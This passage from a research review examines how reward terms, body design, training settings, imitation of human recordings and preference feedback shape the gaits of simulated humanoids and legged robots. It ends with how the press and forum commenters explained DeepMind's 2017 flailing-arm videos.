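*Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, compares four rewards over ten seeds each. The full reward produced the closest match to human data, and rewarding speed alone produced the worst. A reward with the pain terms but no effort term fell between the two. The listed variants do not include effort without pain, so the evidence for that case is the observation about the knees.

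The researchers also tried a constant effort penalty, an estimate of metabolic energy, and energy use per distance. Some of these produced low muscle activity, but the joint movements were further from human ones. They conjecture that "energy minimization is not enough of an incentive for human-like gait" when the learning algorithm is this flexible, though a better estimate of human energy use might work better. The result is still some evidence against the idea that a humanoid would move like a person if its reward gave more weight to energy use.

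Odd movements can result from the lack of a specific reward term, such as a penalty for collisions between body parts. When the researchers trained the models to run, they removed the effort penalty and rewarded speed without a limit. The models often crossed their legs, knocked them together and hopped until the researchers added the collision penalty.

None of the four models had arms to control, so these results are about the lower body. The model with 80 muscles swayed from side to side, especially when running, and the 2023 paper suggests that adding arms might reduce this. Adding them would also be a useful test of whether such a model learns to swing its arms like a person, because swinging them could reduce the sway but would take muscle effort.

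The shape of the body can also affect the outcome of training. In *Bioinspired morphology and task curricula for learning locomotion in bipedal muscle-actuated systems*, Badie, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025) sought a single policy for standing, walking and running. They first trained a muscle-driven model with the size and proportions of a four-year-old, then switched to an adult body. With ten seeds per condition, this approach worked, but training on the adult body throughout did not, nor did starting with an adult body shrunk evenly to the child's weight.

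The two small bodies weighed the same but had different proportions. A real child has relatively light legs, so random muscle signals move them further and faster. All conditions ended with the same adult body and task, so a solution existed that the failed runs did not reach. Badie and colleagues measured rewards and speed errors, so their result is better at explaining why training gets stuck than what a stuck gait looks like.

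### Changes to the task

Settings that look like technical details can change the gait even when the body stays the same. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied such settings on the Roboschool bodies, using TD3 and generally ten seeds per setting.

To test the effect of the survival bonus, a two-legged walker was trained with 0, 1 or 5 points per step, and all three versions were then tested without the bonus. The version trained with 1 point scored best by far. The version trained with no bonus tended to fall forwards, and the one trained with 5 points balanced without ever taking a step.

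Stronger motors can make a gait less natural. Reda and colleagues describe a 2019 thesis by Farzad Abdolhosseini, in which he multiplied the motors' torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained with PPO. Higher limits led to higher rewards, while lower limits made training get stuck more often. Below a certain strength, the body could not learn to walk. But Reda and colleagues associate high limits with unnatural movement, so a higher reward may come with a less natural gait. They suggest starting with strong motors and gradually weakening them, much as Yu and colleagues withdrew their help.

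When Yu and colleagues greatly increased their humanoid's leg strength, it hopped. They call the result preliminary, but it makes mechanical sense, because a leg has to be strong to carry the whole body on its own. Arms are much lighter than the rest of the body, so even a modest shoulder motor can hold them up or swing them fast.

The range of starting poses mostly affects robustness. Reda and colleagues trained the walker either from nearly the same pose every time or from a wide range of joint angles. The walker trained from nearly the same pose scored 2,459 when it started from that pose, but 199 when its starting joint angles were drawn from half of the full range. A walker trained on that half range scored 1,792 in the same test. Training from a narrow set of poses can thus produce a policy that works only near those poses. Training on a wide range makes learning harder and usually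 lowers the final score.

Reda and colleagues also compared two ways of handling episodes that end at the time limit. An algorithm can treat the last step as if no reward could follow, or estimate the reward that would have followed if the episode had continued. Estimating the reward clearly improved scores, especially for bodies that rarely fall. The researchers did not vary the height at which a body counts as fallen, so their results don't show whether DeepMind's two termination rules led to different gaits.

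These experiments all measured reward. Descriptions such as "falls forwards" or "never steps" cover the extreme failures, but a walker that scores 2,400 could look graceful or ridiculous. Most of the bodies also have no arms. The humanoid experiment that comes closest to addressing posture gave the policy the joints' positions as well as their angles. The humanoid learned faster but ended with the same score.

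### Two ways to swing the arms

Ayyıldız and Polat (2026), in *Human-like arm swing strategies in ES–SAC humanoid gait*, trained a simulated humanoid with a normal arm swing, an anti-normal (same-side) swing, or locked arms. They used a method that combines an evolution strategy with SAC, and ran five seeds per condition.

The body has eight motors, three in each leg and one at each shoulder. The elbows and wrists are locked, and the arms can only swing forwards and backwards, so the experiment compares two orderly patterns. The researchers trained the policies only on flat ground, then tested them there and on a rough track with bumps and hollows a few centimetres in size.

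| | Normal | Anti-normal | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, flat (m/s) | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Speed, rough (m/s) | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.06 |
| Distance from centre line, flat (m) | 0.224 | 0.228 | 0.181 |
| Distance from centre line, rough (m) | 0.452 | 0.284 | 0.329 |
| Power per unit of speed, flat (J/m) | 546 | 557 | 534 |
| Power per unit of speed, rough (J/m) | 482 | 554 | 491 |
| Torque per unit of speed, flat (N·m·s/m) | 210 | 190 | 196 |
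| Torque per unit of speed, rough (N·m·s/m) | 204 | 189 | 187 |

The anti-normal swing was 4 to 5 per cent faster and needed 7 to 10 per cent less torque per unit of speed. The normal swing needed less power per unit of speed, by about 2 per cent on flat ground and 13 per cent on rough ground. The study's abstract also reports that the normal swing tracked better on rough ground, but in the measurements the anti-normal swing kept closer to the centre line there. On flat ground, the normal swing kept closer by just 4 millimetres.

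The differences on rough ground are uncertain. The normal and anti-normal swings differ by 72 joules per metre in power per unit of speed, but the middle half of the results across rough tracks spans 185 joules per metre for the normal swing and 164 for the anti-normal one. The tracking figures also overlap.

Which swing is more efficient in these results depends on whether one counts torque or power, so it is hard to explain the natural gait by efficiency alone. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by how fast the joint turns, so a motor holding a limb in place uses torque but no power. The usual reward formulas penalise squared motor commands, which are closer to torque. On flat ground, the anti-normal swing was faster and used less total torque, so a simple reward for speed with a torque penalty would probably favour the less natural swing in this body.

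People, by contrast, use about a quarter more energy with an anti-normal swing, probably because they have to resist the extra twist. The hinges in the simulated legs bend only forwards and backwards, so the legs' rigid structure can resist much of that twist without motor work. A humanoid with hips that rotate might use more energy with an anti-normal swing.

Ayyıldız and Polat rewarded both the normal and the anti-normal arm swing with a term that multiplies the angle of each shoulder by the angle of the opposite hip, and reversed its sign for the anti-normal swing. They describe the term's weight as small, but according to their own figures it could add as much as 1.5 points per step, while the whole power penalty was about 0.4 points for the normal swing on flat ground. The experiment therefore does not indicate which swing a humanoid would learn without a reward for arm movement.

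Because of the same term, the comparison with locked arms doesn't settle whether a humanoid trained without arm movement can go just as fast. The humanoids with locked arms were about 35 per cent slower than those with a normal swing, but they also trained without the term. The term grows with the hip angles, so it rewards long strides as well as arm swing. The humanoids with locked arms may have been slower because they couldn't use their arms, because their training rewarded long strides less, or both.

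### Does richer terrain remove odd gaits?

Heess and colleagues expected varied terrain to discourage idiosyncratic gaits. To test robustness, they compared planar walkers and quadrupeds trained on hurdles with others trained on flat ground. Those trained on hurdles did clearly better under some of the unfamiliar conditions.

The experiment supports the claim about robustness for those two bodies, but it is weak evidence about odd gaits. The researchers compared representative policies and measured reward, not how the bodies moved. Both bodies also behaved much the same across seeds, so the terrain had little variety to remove. This comparison left out the humanoid, whose gaits varied far more. DeepMind did train the humanoid on an open plane to compare algorithms, but published only the learning curves.

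Some of the humanoids in the obstacle-course video flailed even though they had trained on varied terrain, so varied terrain is not enough to prevent flailing. Heess and colleagues do not claim that it is. The hypothesis requires only that flailing be more common after training on flat ground, which might still be true.

A gait can also be robust without looking natural. Schumacher and colleagues compared a learned policy for their 18-muscle model with a controller that imitates human reflexes. They considered the reflex controller's gait more natural, but it covered only 2.5 metres on average on ground with random slopes. The learned policy covered 10.4 metres, although it had trained only on flat ground.

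Rough ground can also change what counts as natural movement. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained four-legged robots to use little energy. The robots developed regular gaits like those of horses and sheep on flat ground, but irregular ones on rough ground, where Fu and colleagues say animals also move irregularly. An irregular step on a hurdle course may therefore be a sensible response to the hurdle rather than a habit that training failed to remove.

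A fair test of Heess and colleagues' hypothesis would be to train the same humanoid with the same reward on flat ground and on hurdles, with dozens of seeds each, and record the joint angles. If they are right, the hurdle runs should end in fewer kinds of gait. The arms might vary as much on hurdles as on flat ground, since raised hands don't get in the way of clearing a hurdle.

### What no experiment has separated

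These studies isolate several influences on the legs and on balance, including the symmetry loss, the size of the survival bonus and the proportions of a child's body. The evidence about arms is less clear. Yu and colleagues' humanoid relaxed its arms after training with a heavy effort penalty, outside help and a symmetry loss, any of which could have contributed. The researchers do not describe what its arms did without the symmetry loss.

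A more direct experiment would raise the penalty on the arm motors alone. The legs could then work as hard as before, so the penalty would be less likely to stop the humanoid from learning to walk. If the arms moved less and the humanoid ran just as well, the extra movement was probably unnecessary, but if it slowed down or fell more often, the arms had been useful. None of these studies tried this or weakened the shoulder motors while leaving the legs at full strength.

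The termination rule also needs its own test, because a humanoid that must keep its head above 1.1 metres has to stay more upright than one that may crouch, and an upright body may need its arms more for balance. A researcher could vary only the minimum head height and measure how high the hands go.

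## What engineers add to get natural movement

Engineers who need a humanoid to move naturally usually change several things at once, so their work rarely isolates the cause of an odd gait. It does show what they added to a simple reward. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* divides their methods into two groups: learning from recordings of people, and writing careful reward terms without recordings. A few researchers have also used people's choices between video clips.

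### Learning from recordings of people

In July 2017, the same month as the obstacle-course paper, DeepMind also published *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017). Its humanoid had 56 motors, compared with 21 on the obstacle courses. Merel and colleagues first tested whether starting poses alone could change the gait of humanoids rewarded for running forwards. Some humanoids started each episode in a random pose, and others in a pose from a recording of a person. Those that started in random poses learned an "extremely unnatural sideways skip", while those that started in human poses learned a gait that was still awkward but looked more natural. Merel and colleagues call the effect dramatic and reliable.

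Few other experiments change one condition and compare how the gaits look. The same reward allowed both the skip and the more natural gait, and the starting poses influenced which one the humanoid learned. Merel and colleagues don't report the scores of the two gaits, so the skip could be a local optimum or could score as well as the more natural gait.

For the imitation itself, they trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the humanoid's movement from the recordings. At each step it estimates the probability D that what it receives came from a recording, and the humanoid earns

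r = −log(1 − D)

The humanoid's reward is about 0.1 if the discriminator estimates a 10 per cent chance that the movement is human, and 2.3 if it estimates 90 per cent. Engineers don't have to define what makes a walk look human, because the discriminator learns to tell human movement from the humanoid's. It trains alongside the humanoid, so the humanoid has to keep improving to earn the same reward.

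In their first attempt, Merel and colleagues trained a humanoid on less than 30 seconds of recorded walking, and its arms jerked unnaturally. They suspect that comparing joint angles was the problem, because small errors at each joint add up between the torso and the hand. They then gave the discriminator the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis, and a few measures of the body's overall motion, and the walk improved dramatically. They also changed the policy's inputs, so the change to the discriminator may not explain all of the improvement. Still, human examples evidently don't guarantee calm arms if the comparison captures arm position poorly.

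A year later, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, used a simpler reward. The humanoid gets a clip of one movement and earns points for matching it moment by moment:

r = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × joint speed + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

Each of the four scores is 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. For example, the pose score is exp(−2 × the sum of the squared joint errors), with the errors in radians. Engineers can add a second reward to this one for a task such as walking in a given direction.

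Arm position has a large effect on this reward, whereas DeepMind's 2017 formula barely penalizes raised hands. A humanoid that copies a running clip perfectly, except that both arms are 90 degrees too high at the shoulder, loses about 80 per cent of the imitation reward. Its pose score falls to 0.00005, and its score for hands and feet is also close to zero.

The same formula gives almost no guidance to a humanoid that is far from the clip's pose. Lowering both arms from 90 degrees too high to 80 would add only about 0.0002 points. Peng and colleagues start each episode at a random moment of the clip, so the humanoid spends much of its early training close to the right pose. Random starts matter most for acrobatics. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), a blog post by the DeepMimic team, reports that without them, a humanoid training to do a backflip just hopped backwards.

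The post also lists the common faults of characters trained by reinforcement learning: jittering, asymmetric gaits and "excessive movement of limbs". In the paper, Peng and colleagues cite DeepMind's obstacle-course humanoids as an example of "extraneous upper body motion, peculiar gaits, and unrealistic posture". They were presenting a competing method and had a reason to stress these faults, but they were outside DeepMind and their description largely matches those of DeepMind's own team and people who watched the video. The paper is also one of the few research papers to single out the upper body.

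Peng and colleagues say that penalties for effort and impact take a lot of insight to design and often bring only modest improvements. That may be too pessimistic. In the same year, Yu and colleagues used a heavy effort penalty to get a humanoid to relax its arms, although they also used outside help and a symmetry loss.

DeepMimic needs very little data. The walking clip lasts 1.26 seconds and the running clip 0.8 seconds, about one cycle of the movement each. Training on the walk took 61 million steps, or about 23 days of simulated time. A greater drawback is that the method restricts how the humanoid can move. The policy receives a number indicating how far through the clip it should be, and it loses reward for any departure from the clip at that moment, even one that would help with the task. Researchers can loosen this restriction by using several clips and rewarding the humanoid for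 whichever one it matches best.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, went back to a discriminator to give the humanoid more freedom. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors. Its reward is

r = 0.5 × task + 0.5 × style

where the task part can be as simple as moving at a target speed. The style part comes from a discriminator that looks at two successive moments of movement. Its training pushes its output D towards 1 for recordings and −1 for the simulated body, and the style score is

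max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

This gives 1 point when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and nothing when D is −1. If raised arms are enough for the discriminator to classify a movement as simulated, the humanoid can lose up to half of the maximum reward, however well it runs.

The clips don't have to be labeled or in any particular order. For an obstacle course, they might show people running, jumping and rolling, and the humanoid learns which movement to use where. The task is close to DeepMind's from 2017, and the reward for getting along the course is similarly simple. The main addition is the style score, which suggests that a simple task reward can work well if something else specifies how to move.

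"Style" here means resemblance to the clips. The researchers also trained humanoids with the styles "Zombie" and "Stealthy", and a humanoid that moved normally would presumably have scored badly on those. A high style score therefore doesn't show that a gait is efficient, stable or even natural.

AMP's extra freedom makes training less predictable. Peng and colleagues warn that adversarial training can be highly unstable, and they had to add a penalty on the discriminator to stabilize it. Training each policy took 100 to 300 million steps, or 39 to 116 days of simulated time, and ran for 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. The method also needs suitable motion clips. For a dinosaur, the DeepMimic team had to use an artist's animation.

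With these methods, simulated bodies can move much as people do, so the bodies themselves don't make flailing unavoidable. But the imitation reward is given directly for that resemblance, so the results don't establish whether a humanoid that moved this way would score higher or lower than a flailing one under a simple reward.

### Asking people which movement looks better

Merel and colleagues had no objective measure of how human a movement looked, so they judged their results by eye. People can also judge movement as part of the training, by watching pairs of clips and choosing the better one in each. A program then infers the reward from their choices.

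The question people are asked has to be fairly specific. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a set of tools for collecting this kind of feedback, has people compare clips of a walking body separately for speed, stride, torso height, preference for one leg, and closeness to human movement. The instructions define most of these in some detail. For leg preference, people look for a gait in which one leg drags the other, and choose "equal" if the body walks normally on both. The walker has no arms, but the same approach would work for a humanoid, and people could judge its arms separately from its legs. The surveys of humanoids described earlier did not ask them to do this.

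In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes reward functions, and a volunteer watches videos of the resulting behaviour and picks the most promising. The model then uses that choice to write new reward functions. When the task was to make a humanoid jump, one humanoid in the first round got off the ground by lifting its legs. The researchers point out that a minimal measure of jumping would probably have selected this version, but the volunteer rejected it. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping, as a person would.

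The example is only a single trial of a jump, but it shows that a few choices can be enough to rule out a strange solution. The researchers needed a person because the leg-lift satisfied the simple measure.

Most studies of humanoid gaits collect people's opinions only after training, when the answers can no longer influence the gaits. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, for example, each student compared ten pairs of clips at that stage. Collecting judgements throughout training takes more of people's time. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, could save time by making the comparisons, but researchers would first have to check that its choices agree with people's, especially about arms.

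### Rewards for physical robots

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the robotics company Figure trained the walking controller for its Figure 02 humanoid. Figure rewarded the controller for following recorded human walking trajectories, and also for matching the requested speed, using little power and coping with pushes and rough ground. It trained the controller entirely in simulation, then ran the same network on ten robots without adjusting it for any of them.

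Figure explains that without a human reference, reinforcement learning can settle on poor solutions that lack features of a human walk, such as heel strikes, toe-offs and arms that swing in time with the legs. The company evidently did not expect its reward terms for speed, power and robustness to reliably produce a human arm swing. However, the post is partly an advertisement, and it gives no reward weights and no comparison with a controller trained without the reference, so it is better evidence of what engineers choose to do than of what would happen without the reference.

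Written terms can also coordinate the arms with the legs. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained one policy to stand, walk and run on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, without motion capture. The policy receives a label for the current gait, and each gait has its own reward terms. The term for the arms is

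−L² − 0.4(L_left − L_right)²

where L is the whole body's angular momentum about the vertical axis, and L_left and L_right are the contributions of the two arms.

The first part penalizes any twist left over when the twists of the arms, legs and torso are added together, so an anti-normal (same-side) swing increases the penalty. The second part makes the arms alternate. When the left arm goes forward and the right arm goes back, both turn the body clockwise as seen from above, so their contributions match and there is no penalty. If both arms go forward, their contributions have opposite signs and the penalty is large.

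An ordinary arm swing satisfies both parts of the term. But the term doesn't restrict the height of the hands, and swinging the arms above the head could produce the same angular momentum as swinging them beside the hips. Other parts of the reward, including one for arm energy, may help keep the arms low.

In simulation, the twist from the arms largely cancelled the twist from the legs during walking and running. The physical robot stood, walked and stopped, but running was shown only in simulation. The researchers did not train a version without the angular momentum term, so it's unclear how much of the coordination came from it. They also mention an earlier controller that learned to alternate the arms with the legs as a side effect of minimising energy, which suggests that such a term is not always necessary.

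### Arms with their own reward

Lee, Jeon and Kim at MIT compared versions with and without such a reward in *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used a 25-kilogram robot whose arms make up 23 per cent of its weight, and trained one policy for the ten leg joints and another for the eight arm joints. The leg policy is rewarded for moving the robot at the requested speed and stepping in rhythm. The arm policy is rewarded for keeping the body's angular momentum about the vertical axis close to a target, which is zero when the robot walks straight ahead, and for reducing angular momentum about the horizontal axes, for example after a push.

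The researchers tested three versions over ten walking steps in simulation: arms with the momentum rewards, arms without them, and arms locked in place. They measured the vertical ground moment, the twist between foot and floor. It was lowest with the momentum rewards and highest when the arms could move but had no momentum reward, so by this measure free arms without the reward were worse than locked ones.

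This is some of the most direct evidence that training can leave a humanoid with harmful arm movements. But unlike in the standard Humanoid task, the arms in this experiment had their own reward. Without the momentum terms, that reward only regulated the arms' own movement, so it included nothing extra for helping the robot walk. On Humanoid, one score covers the whole body, so an arm swing that prevents falls earns more reward. The experiment shows that arms can disturb a gait when they aren't rewarded for helping it, but it doesn't show how often this happens when arms and legs share a reward.

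Arms trained with the momentum rewards also helped the robot recover from disturbances. When Lee and colleagues applied random twisting forces to its body, it stayed up about 23 per cent more often than with locked arms. Its recovery movements might look like flailing to someone who hadn't noticed the disturbance. The physical robot walked at up to 1.3 m/s with its arms alternating with its legs, and crossed stairs without cameras.

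Over ten seeds, a single policy for the whole body also learned more slowly than separate policies and matched the requested speed less well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to adding the arm and leg rewards together, which makes it harder to improve one without disturbing the other. The same problem could affect an ordinary humanoid.

### A short list of rewards

Rewards for humanoid robots have often contained 20 or more terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used fewer than ten to train walking controllers for two robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, with fast versions of SAC and TD3. The table lists all the terms they used for walking.

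| Reward or penalty | Purpose | Concerns posture? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and turning rate | Follow the commands | No |
| Foot height | Guide the foot as it swings forward | No |
| Default pose | Avoid extreme joint positions | Yes, the joints |
| Feet | Keep the feet parallel and stop them from crossing | Yes, the feet |
| Staying up | Reward each step without a fall | No |
| Upright torso | Keep the torso close to vertical | Yes, the torso |
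| Action rate | Avoid sudden changes in the commands | No |

Three of the seven entries concern posture, whereas DeepMind's 2017 formula for the humanoid had no posture terms. The default-pose penalty probably matters most for the arms, since raised arms are far from an ordinary standing pose. The penalty on sudden changes also discourages thrashing, unlike DeepMind's torque penalty, which did not depend on how smoothly the arms moved.

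The list has no penalty for effort, so if these robots keep their arms down, a torque penalty is not the reason. This fits the earlier evidence that an effort penalty is not the only way to get natural movement, or a reliable one.

The method also ends an episode if any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground. It adds mirrored copies of the training data to encourage a symmetrical walk, and this also speeds up learning. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up for longer, much as Schumacher and colleagues delayed their effort penalty. These choices rule out many styles of movement, although Seo and colleagues say they did not want to enforce a particular one.

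Many robot controllers also calm the arms by changing what a motor command means. On the standard Humanoid, a command sets a torque, so a command of zero leaves the arm limp. In the controllers by Seo, Lee and Peng and their colleagues, the policy instead outputs joint positions relative to a default pose, and a simple control loop applies the torque needed to reach them. A command of zero then moves the arm to its default position and holds it there. If the policy never learns to use the arms, they should stay close to that position. This could explain much of modern robots' tidy posture even without a posture reward, though none of these papers tests how it affects the arms.

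### Why physical robots look tidier

Videos of robots from 2025 and 2026 rarely show anything like the propeller arm in DeepMind's clips, because engineers add reward terms to prevent dangerous gaits and don't put the remaining bad ones on a robot. The videos therefore don't show that better learning algorithms have made a simple reward enough. Researchers can publish any gait that works in a simulator, but a physical robot's motors have limited strength and can overheat, hard impacts wear out its joints, and a swinging metal arm could injure someone.

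Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, measured what this selection removes. They trained a four-legged robot separately with each of three rewards. The first rewarded only matching the requested speed and turning rate. The second added 13 handwritten terms, most of which penalise bad behaviour that appears when the reward is too vague. The third added a style score from a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German shepherd. The cost of transport in the table is mechanical power divided by weight and speed, so a lower number means the robot does less work to cover the same distance.

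| | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reached, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Speed reached, handwritten terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed reached, dog recordings | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, handwritten terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, dog recordings | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

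The version trained with the task reward alone did very well by that reward. It stayed within 0.02 m/s of the requested speed, while the other two versions missed by as much as 0.08 and 0.09 m/s. But it moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, and it did roughly 5 to 13 times as much work as the version trained on dog recordings. Escontrela and colleagues tested it only in simulation because it was "too violent to deploy on a real robot".

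Someone who saw only the physical robots in this study would have concluded that training produces smooth gaits. The same is probably true of humanoids, but the study is a limited guide to them because its robot had four legs and no arms, and its simplest reward did not penalize effort, whereas DeepMind's included a small penalty.

Engineers also filter out some gaits by changing the simulated conditions during training. Seo and colleagues varied the friction, the robot's mass and the strength of its control loops, and pushed the robot every few seconds. A gait that relies on one exact value of friction would often fail and earn less reward. This should remove many gaits that exploit errors in the simulator, such as those with vibrating feet. It is less likely to remove raised arms, which don't depend on friction.

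Hardware limits rule out violent movement more effectively than odd posture. Thrashing arms would strain a robot's motors, but an arm that points straight up and stays still needs little torque. A robot could walk like that without damaging itself. If no robots do, the likely reasons are the default pose, the posture penalties, human recordings and the engineers' preferences.

Engineers add posture terms to the reward partly as a precaution, and rarely publish what happens without them. A robot's natural movement therefore doesn't show whether simple rewards are now sufficient or would make it flail.

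A robot can look natural and still move differently from a person. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the G1's own walking controller with recordings of 22 people at 28 speeds between 0.5 and 1.85 m/s. Unitree trained this controller with a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation. The robot's hip and knee angles followed the human pattern closely, with correlations usually above 0.8. But it did far more of the work of walking with its knees than people did, and less with its ankles.

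The robot was also less symmetrical than the people at every speed the researchers list, especially in slow walking. At 0.5 m/s, their index of the left-right difference in work was 3.37 for the robot and 0.31 for people. At 1.5 m/s, it was 0.25 for the robot and 0.14 for people. Feng and colleagues suggest that training can settle on any stable gait that satisfies the reward, so symmetry isn't guaranteed unless the designer asks for it. This is another example of redundancy, though most viewers would miss it because the robot looks human enough.

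The explanation is plausible but untested, because Unitree's controller is proprietary and its reward isn't public. The comparison may also make human gait look more symmetric than it is, because it compares one robot with combined data from 22 people. If the researchers averaged across them, one person's limp to the left would partly cancel another's to the right. The study measured only the legs, so it doesn't show whether the G1's arms differ from human arms as well.

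The fast training method of Seo and colleagues would make it practical to test what the posture terms do. A researcher could train humanoids with and without the default-pose penalty, using either position commands or torques, and record where the arms go in simulation. At 15 minutes per run, 100 seeds for each of the four combinations would take about 100 hours on one graphics card.

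## How the public explained the videos

Within days of DeepMind's release on 10 July 2017, news sites were calling the humanoid's running weird, goofy and terrifying, and many said the AI had taught itself to walk. Commenters tried to explain the arm movements, and some of their guesses anticipated ideas that researchers later tested. But hardly anyone seems to have known that the reward already deducted points for effort.

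### News coverage

On the day of the release, SiliconANGLE's sober account, *Google DeepMind is teaching an AI how to walk* (2017), quoted the DeepMind team on how hard it is to describe a complex behaviour accurately to an artificial system, and it didn't mention the arms.

Another early article called the research "just unavoidably weird and funny". It said that everything the figure does is "self-taught" and that the computer devised the movements as the best way of getting from A to B. MacSurfer carries the text without naming the outlet, but it is probably The Verge's report of the same day, since Neowin credits The Verge as a source for a very similar story.

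Jokes about robot uprisings soon followed. On 11 July, New Rising Media's *Google DeepMind AI Learns Parkour* called the result "Adorably Terrifying" and compared the humanoid to the inflatable tube men that flap outside car dealerships. Tech Insider, a Business Insider channel, released the video "Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk" a day later. WizTracker's *Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk* (2017) preserves the date and the video's description, including the claim that the AI learned "without any prior guidance". beSpacific quotes the same words from Business Insider, along with the verdict "as impressive as it is goofy".

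Open Culture's *Google's DeepMind AI Teaches Itself to Walk, and the Results Are Kooky* (2017) also warned that an AI that learns to walk in hours could take people's jobs within years. The A.V. Club's *Damn it, Google, stop teaching AI how to walk around* treated the threat entirely as a joke. It is undated, but it responds to the Tech Insider video as that week's news.

These articles are not independent of each other. Neowin drew on The Verge, The A.V. Club drew on Tech Insider, and both Science Space & Robots and Digital Journal's *AI learns to run, with a wobble* drew on ExtremeTech. One or two writers may therefore have chosen a phrase that appears on ten sites. The headlines are good evidence of which descriptions were going around in July 2017, but it would take a survey to find out what the public as a whole believed. Plenty of people will click on a headline about a terrifying AI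 because they expect a silly video.

### "Taught itself to walk"

The claim is partly right. Nobody showed the humanoid a person walking, and the reward had no terms for legs or steps. Scroll.in's *Google's Artificial Intelligent 'DeepMind' can now walk* reports this accurately in its text, although the headline adds that "no one taught it".

Heess and colleagues guided the training by writing the reward, deciding when an episode ended, and building courses that mixed easy obstacles with hard ones. They also split the policy network into one part for information about the body and another for the terrain, which made learning much faster than with an ordinary network.

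"Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments" says in its abstract that the skills emerged "without explicit reward-based guidance", meaning that jumping and crouching had no reward of their own. Two days later, Tech Insider told viewers that there had been no prior guidance at all. Digital Journal wrote more cautiously that the problems needed "very little human input".

Saying that the AI taught itself makes the flailing look like its own choice. Neowin, for example, wrote that the AI "had very different ideas to us" about how to use arms. But the flailing need not reflect any idea, since changing only the random seed can produce a different gait, and the arms may hardly affect the score.

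AI Myths, a website on misconceptions about AI, criticises such headlines for hiding the decisions people make, though it doesn't discuss the walking videos. It repeats advice from the news site Skynet Today to explain what humans contributed and to add caveats when saying that programs "learn". Kurenkov, in *AI Coverage Best Practices, According to AI Researchers*, warns that even responsible journalists can spread subtle misconceptions through word choice. A headline such as "Researchers reward simulated body for speed, and it learns to run" would have attracted fewer readers, but they would have known to start with the reward when looking for an explanation.

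Most of the articles mentioned the reward further down. In *These robots are teaching themselves to walk, run and jump*, Edmond wrote for the World Economic Forum that the simulations had only high-level objectives, such as moving forwards without falling. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google's DeepMind AI has taught itself to walk* quoted the researchers as saying that designing a sensible reward for skills like jumping "is not easy".

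Readers rarely learned that the reward included penalties. The A.V. Club, summarising the Tech Insider video, wrote that the figures had senses, an incentive to get from one point to another, "and nothing else". An Engadget article, whose text is reproduced on downes.ca under the title *Google DeepMind AI learns to creatively move around obstacles*, does mention penalties, but says they were for more complex programs. The torque penalty applied to every body on every course. Anyone who had heard only about the incentive could reasonably conclude that waving the arms was not penalised.

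### Explanations on MetaFilter

MetaFilter, a community website where members post and discuss links, has a thread on the video titled *Maybe Don't Force Your Rapidly Developing AI to Play QWOP?* (2017), with about 30 comments from 13 and 14 July. (QWOP is a browser game in which the player controls a runner's thighs and calves separately, and the runner usually falls over.) The commenters were a small, self-selected group, and some said they knew little about machine learning, but they offered more explanations for the flailing arms than any of the news articles did.

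Five minutes after the thread opened, someone asked why the humanoid had learned to wave its arms when human runners hold theirs as close to the body as possible. It was the right question to ask, but the premise is wrong. People swing their arms when they run, and runners in a study by Arellano and Kram used 9 per cent more energy with their arms across their chests than when they swung them.

The most popular explanation in the MetaFilter thread was that the simulation didn't include getting tired. It got 14 favourites, the site's equivalent of likes, while the most detailed explanation got four. Favourites are a poor measure of agreement, since this comment was early and funny, and two outright jokes got 15 each. On the same day, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reached the same conclusion, writing that the humanoid needs "some energy constraint"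 to look less like Monty Python (HN Theater, *Hacker News Comments on Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk*).

One commenter suggested that the arms waved because the motors never tired. The motors didn't tire, and although effort did lower the reward, running every arm motor at full effort would have lowered it by only about 3 per cent. But a small penalty for waving doesn't explain why the arms moved instead of staying still. The next day the same commenter raised another objection, that sprinters don't wave their arms like that either. This is a good point, since a sprint is over in seconds and a sprinter isn't trying to save energy.

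Another early comment suggested that the humanoid uses its arms for balance, like a child pretending to be an aeroplane, and also that the flapping is a "long-since vestigial strategy" that training hasn't removed yet. The balance explanation is mechanically plausible, but Heess and colleagues never locked the arms to see whether their humanoid would fall.

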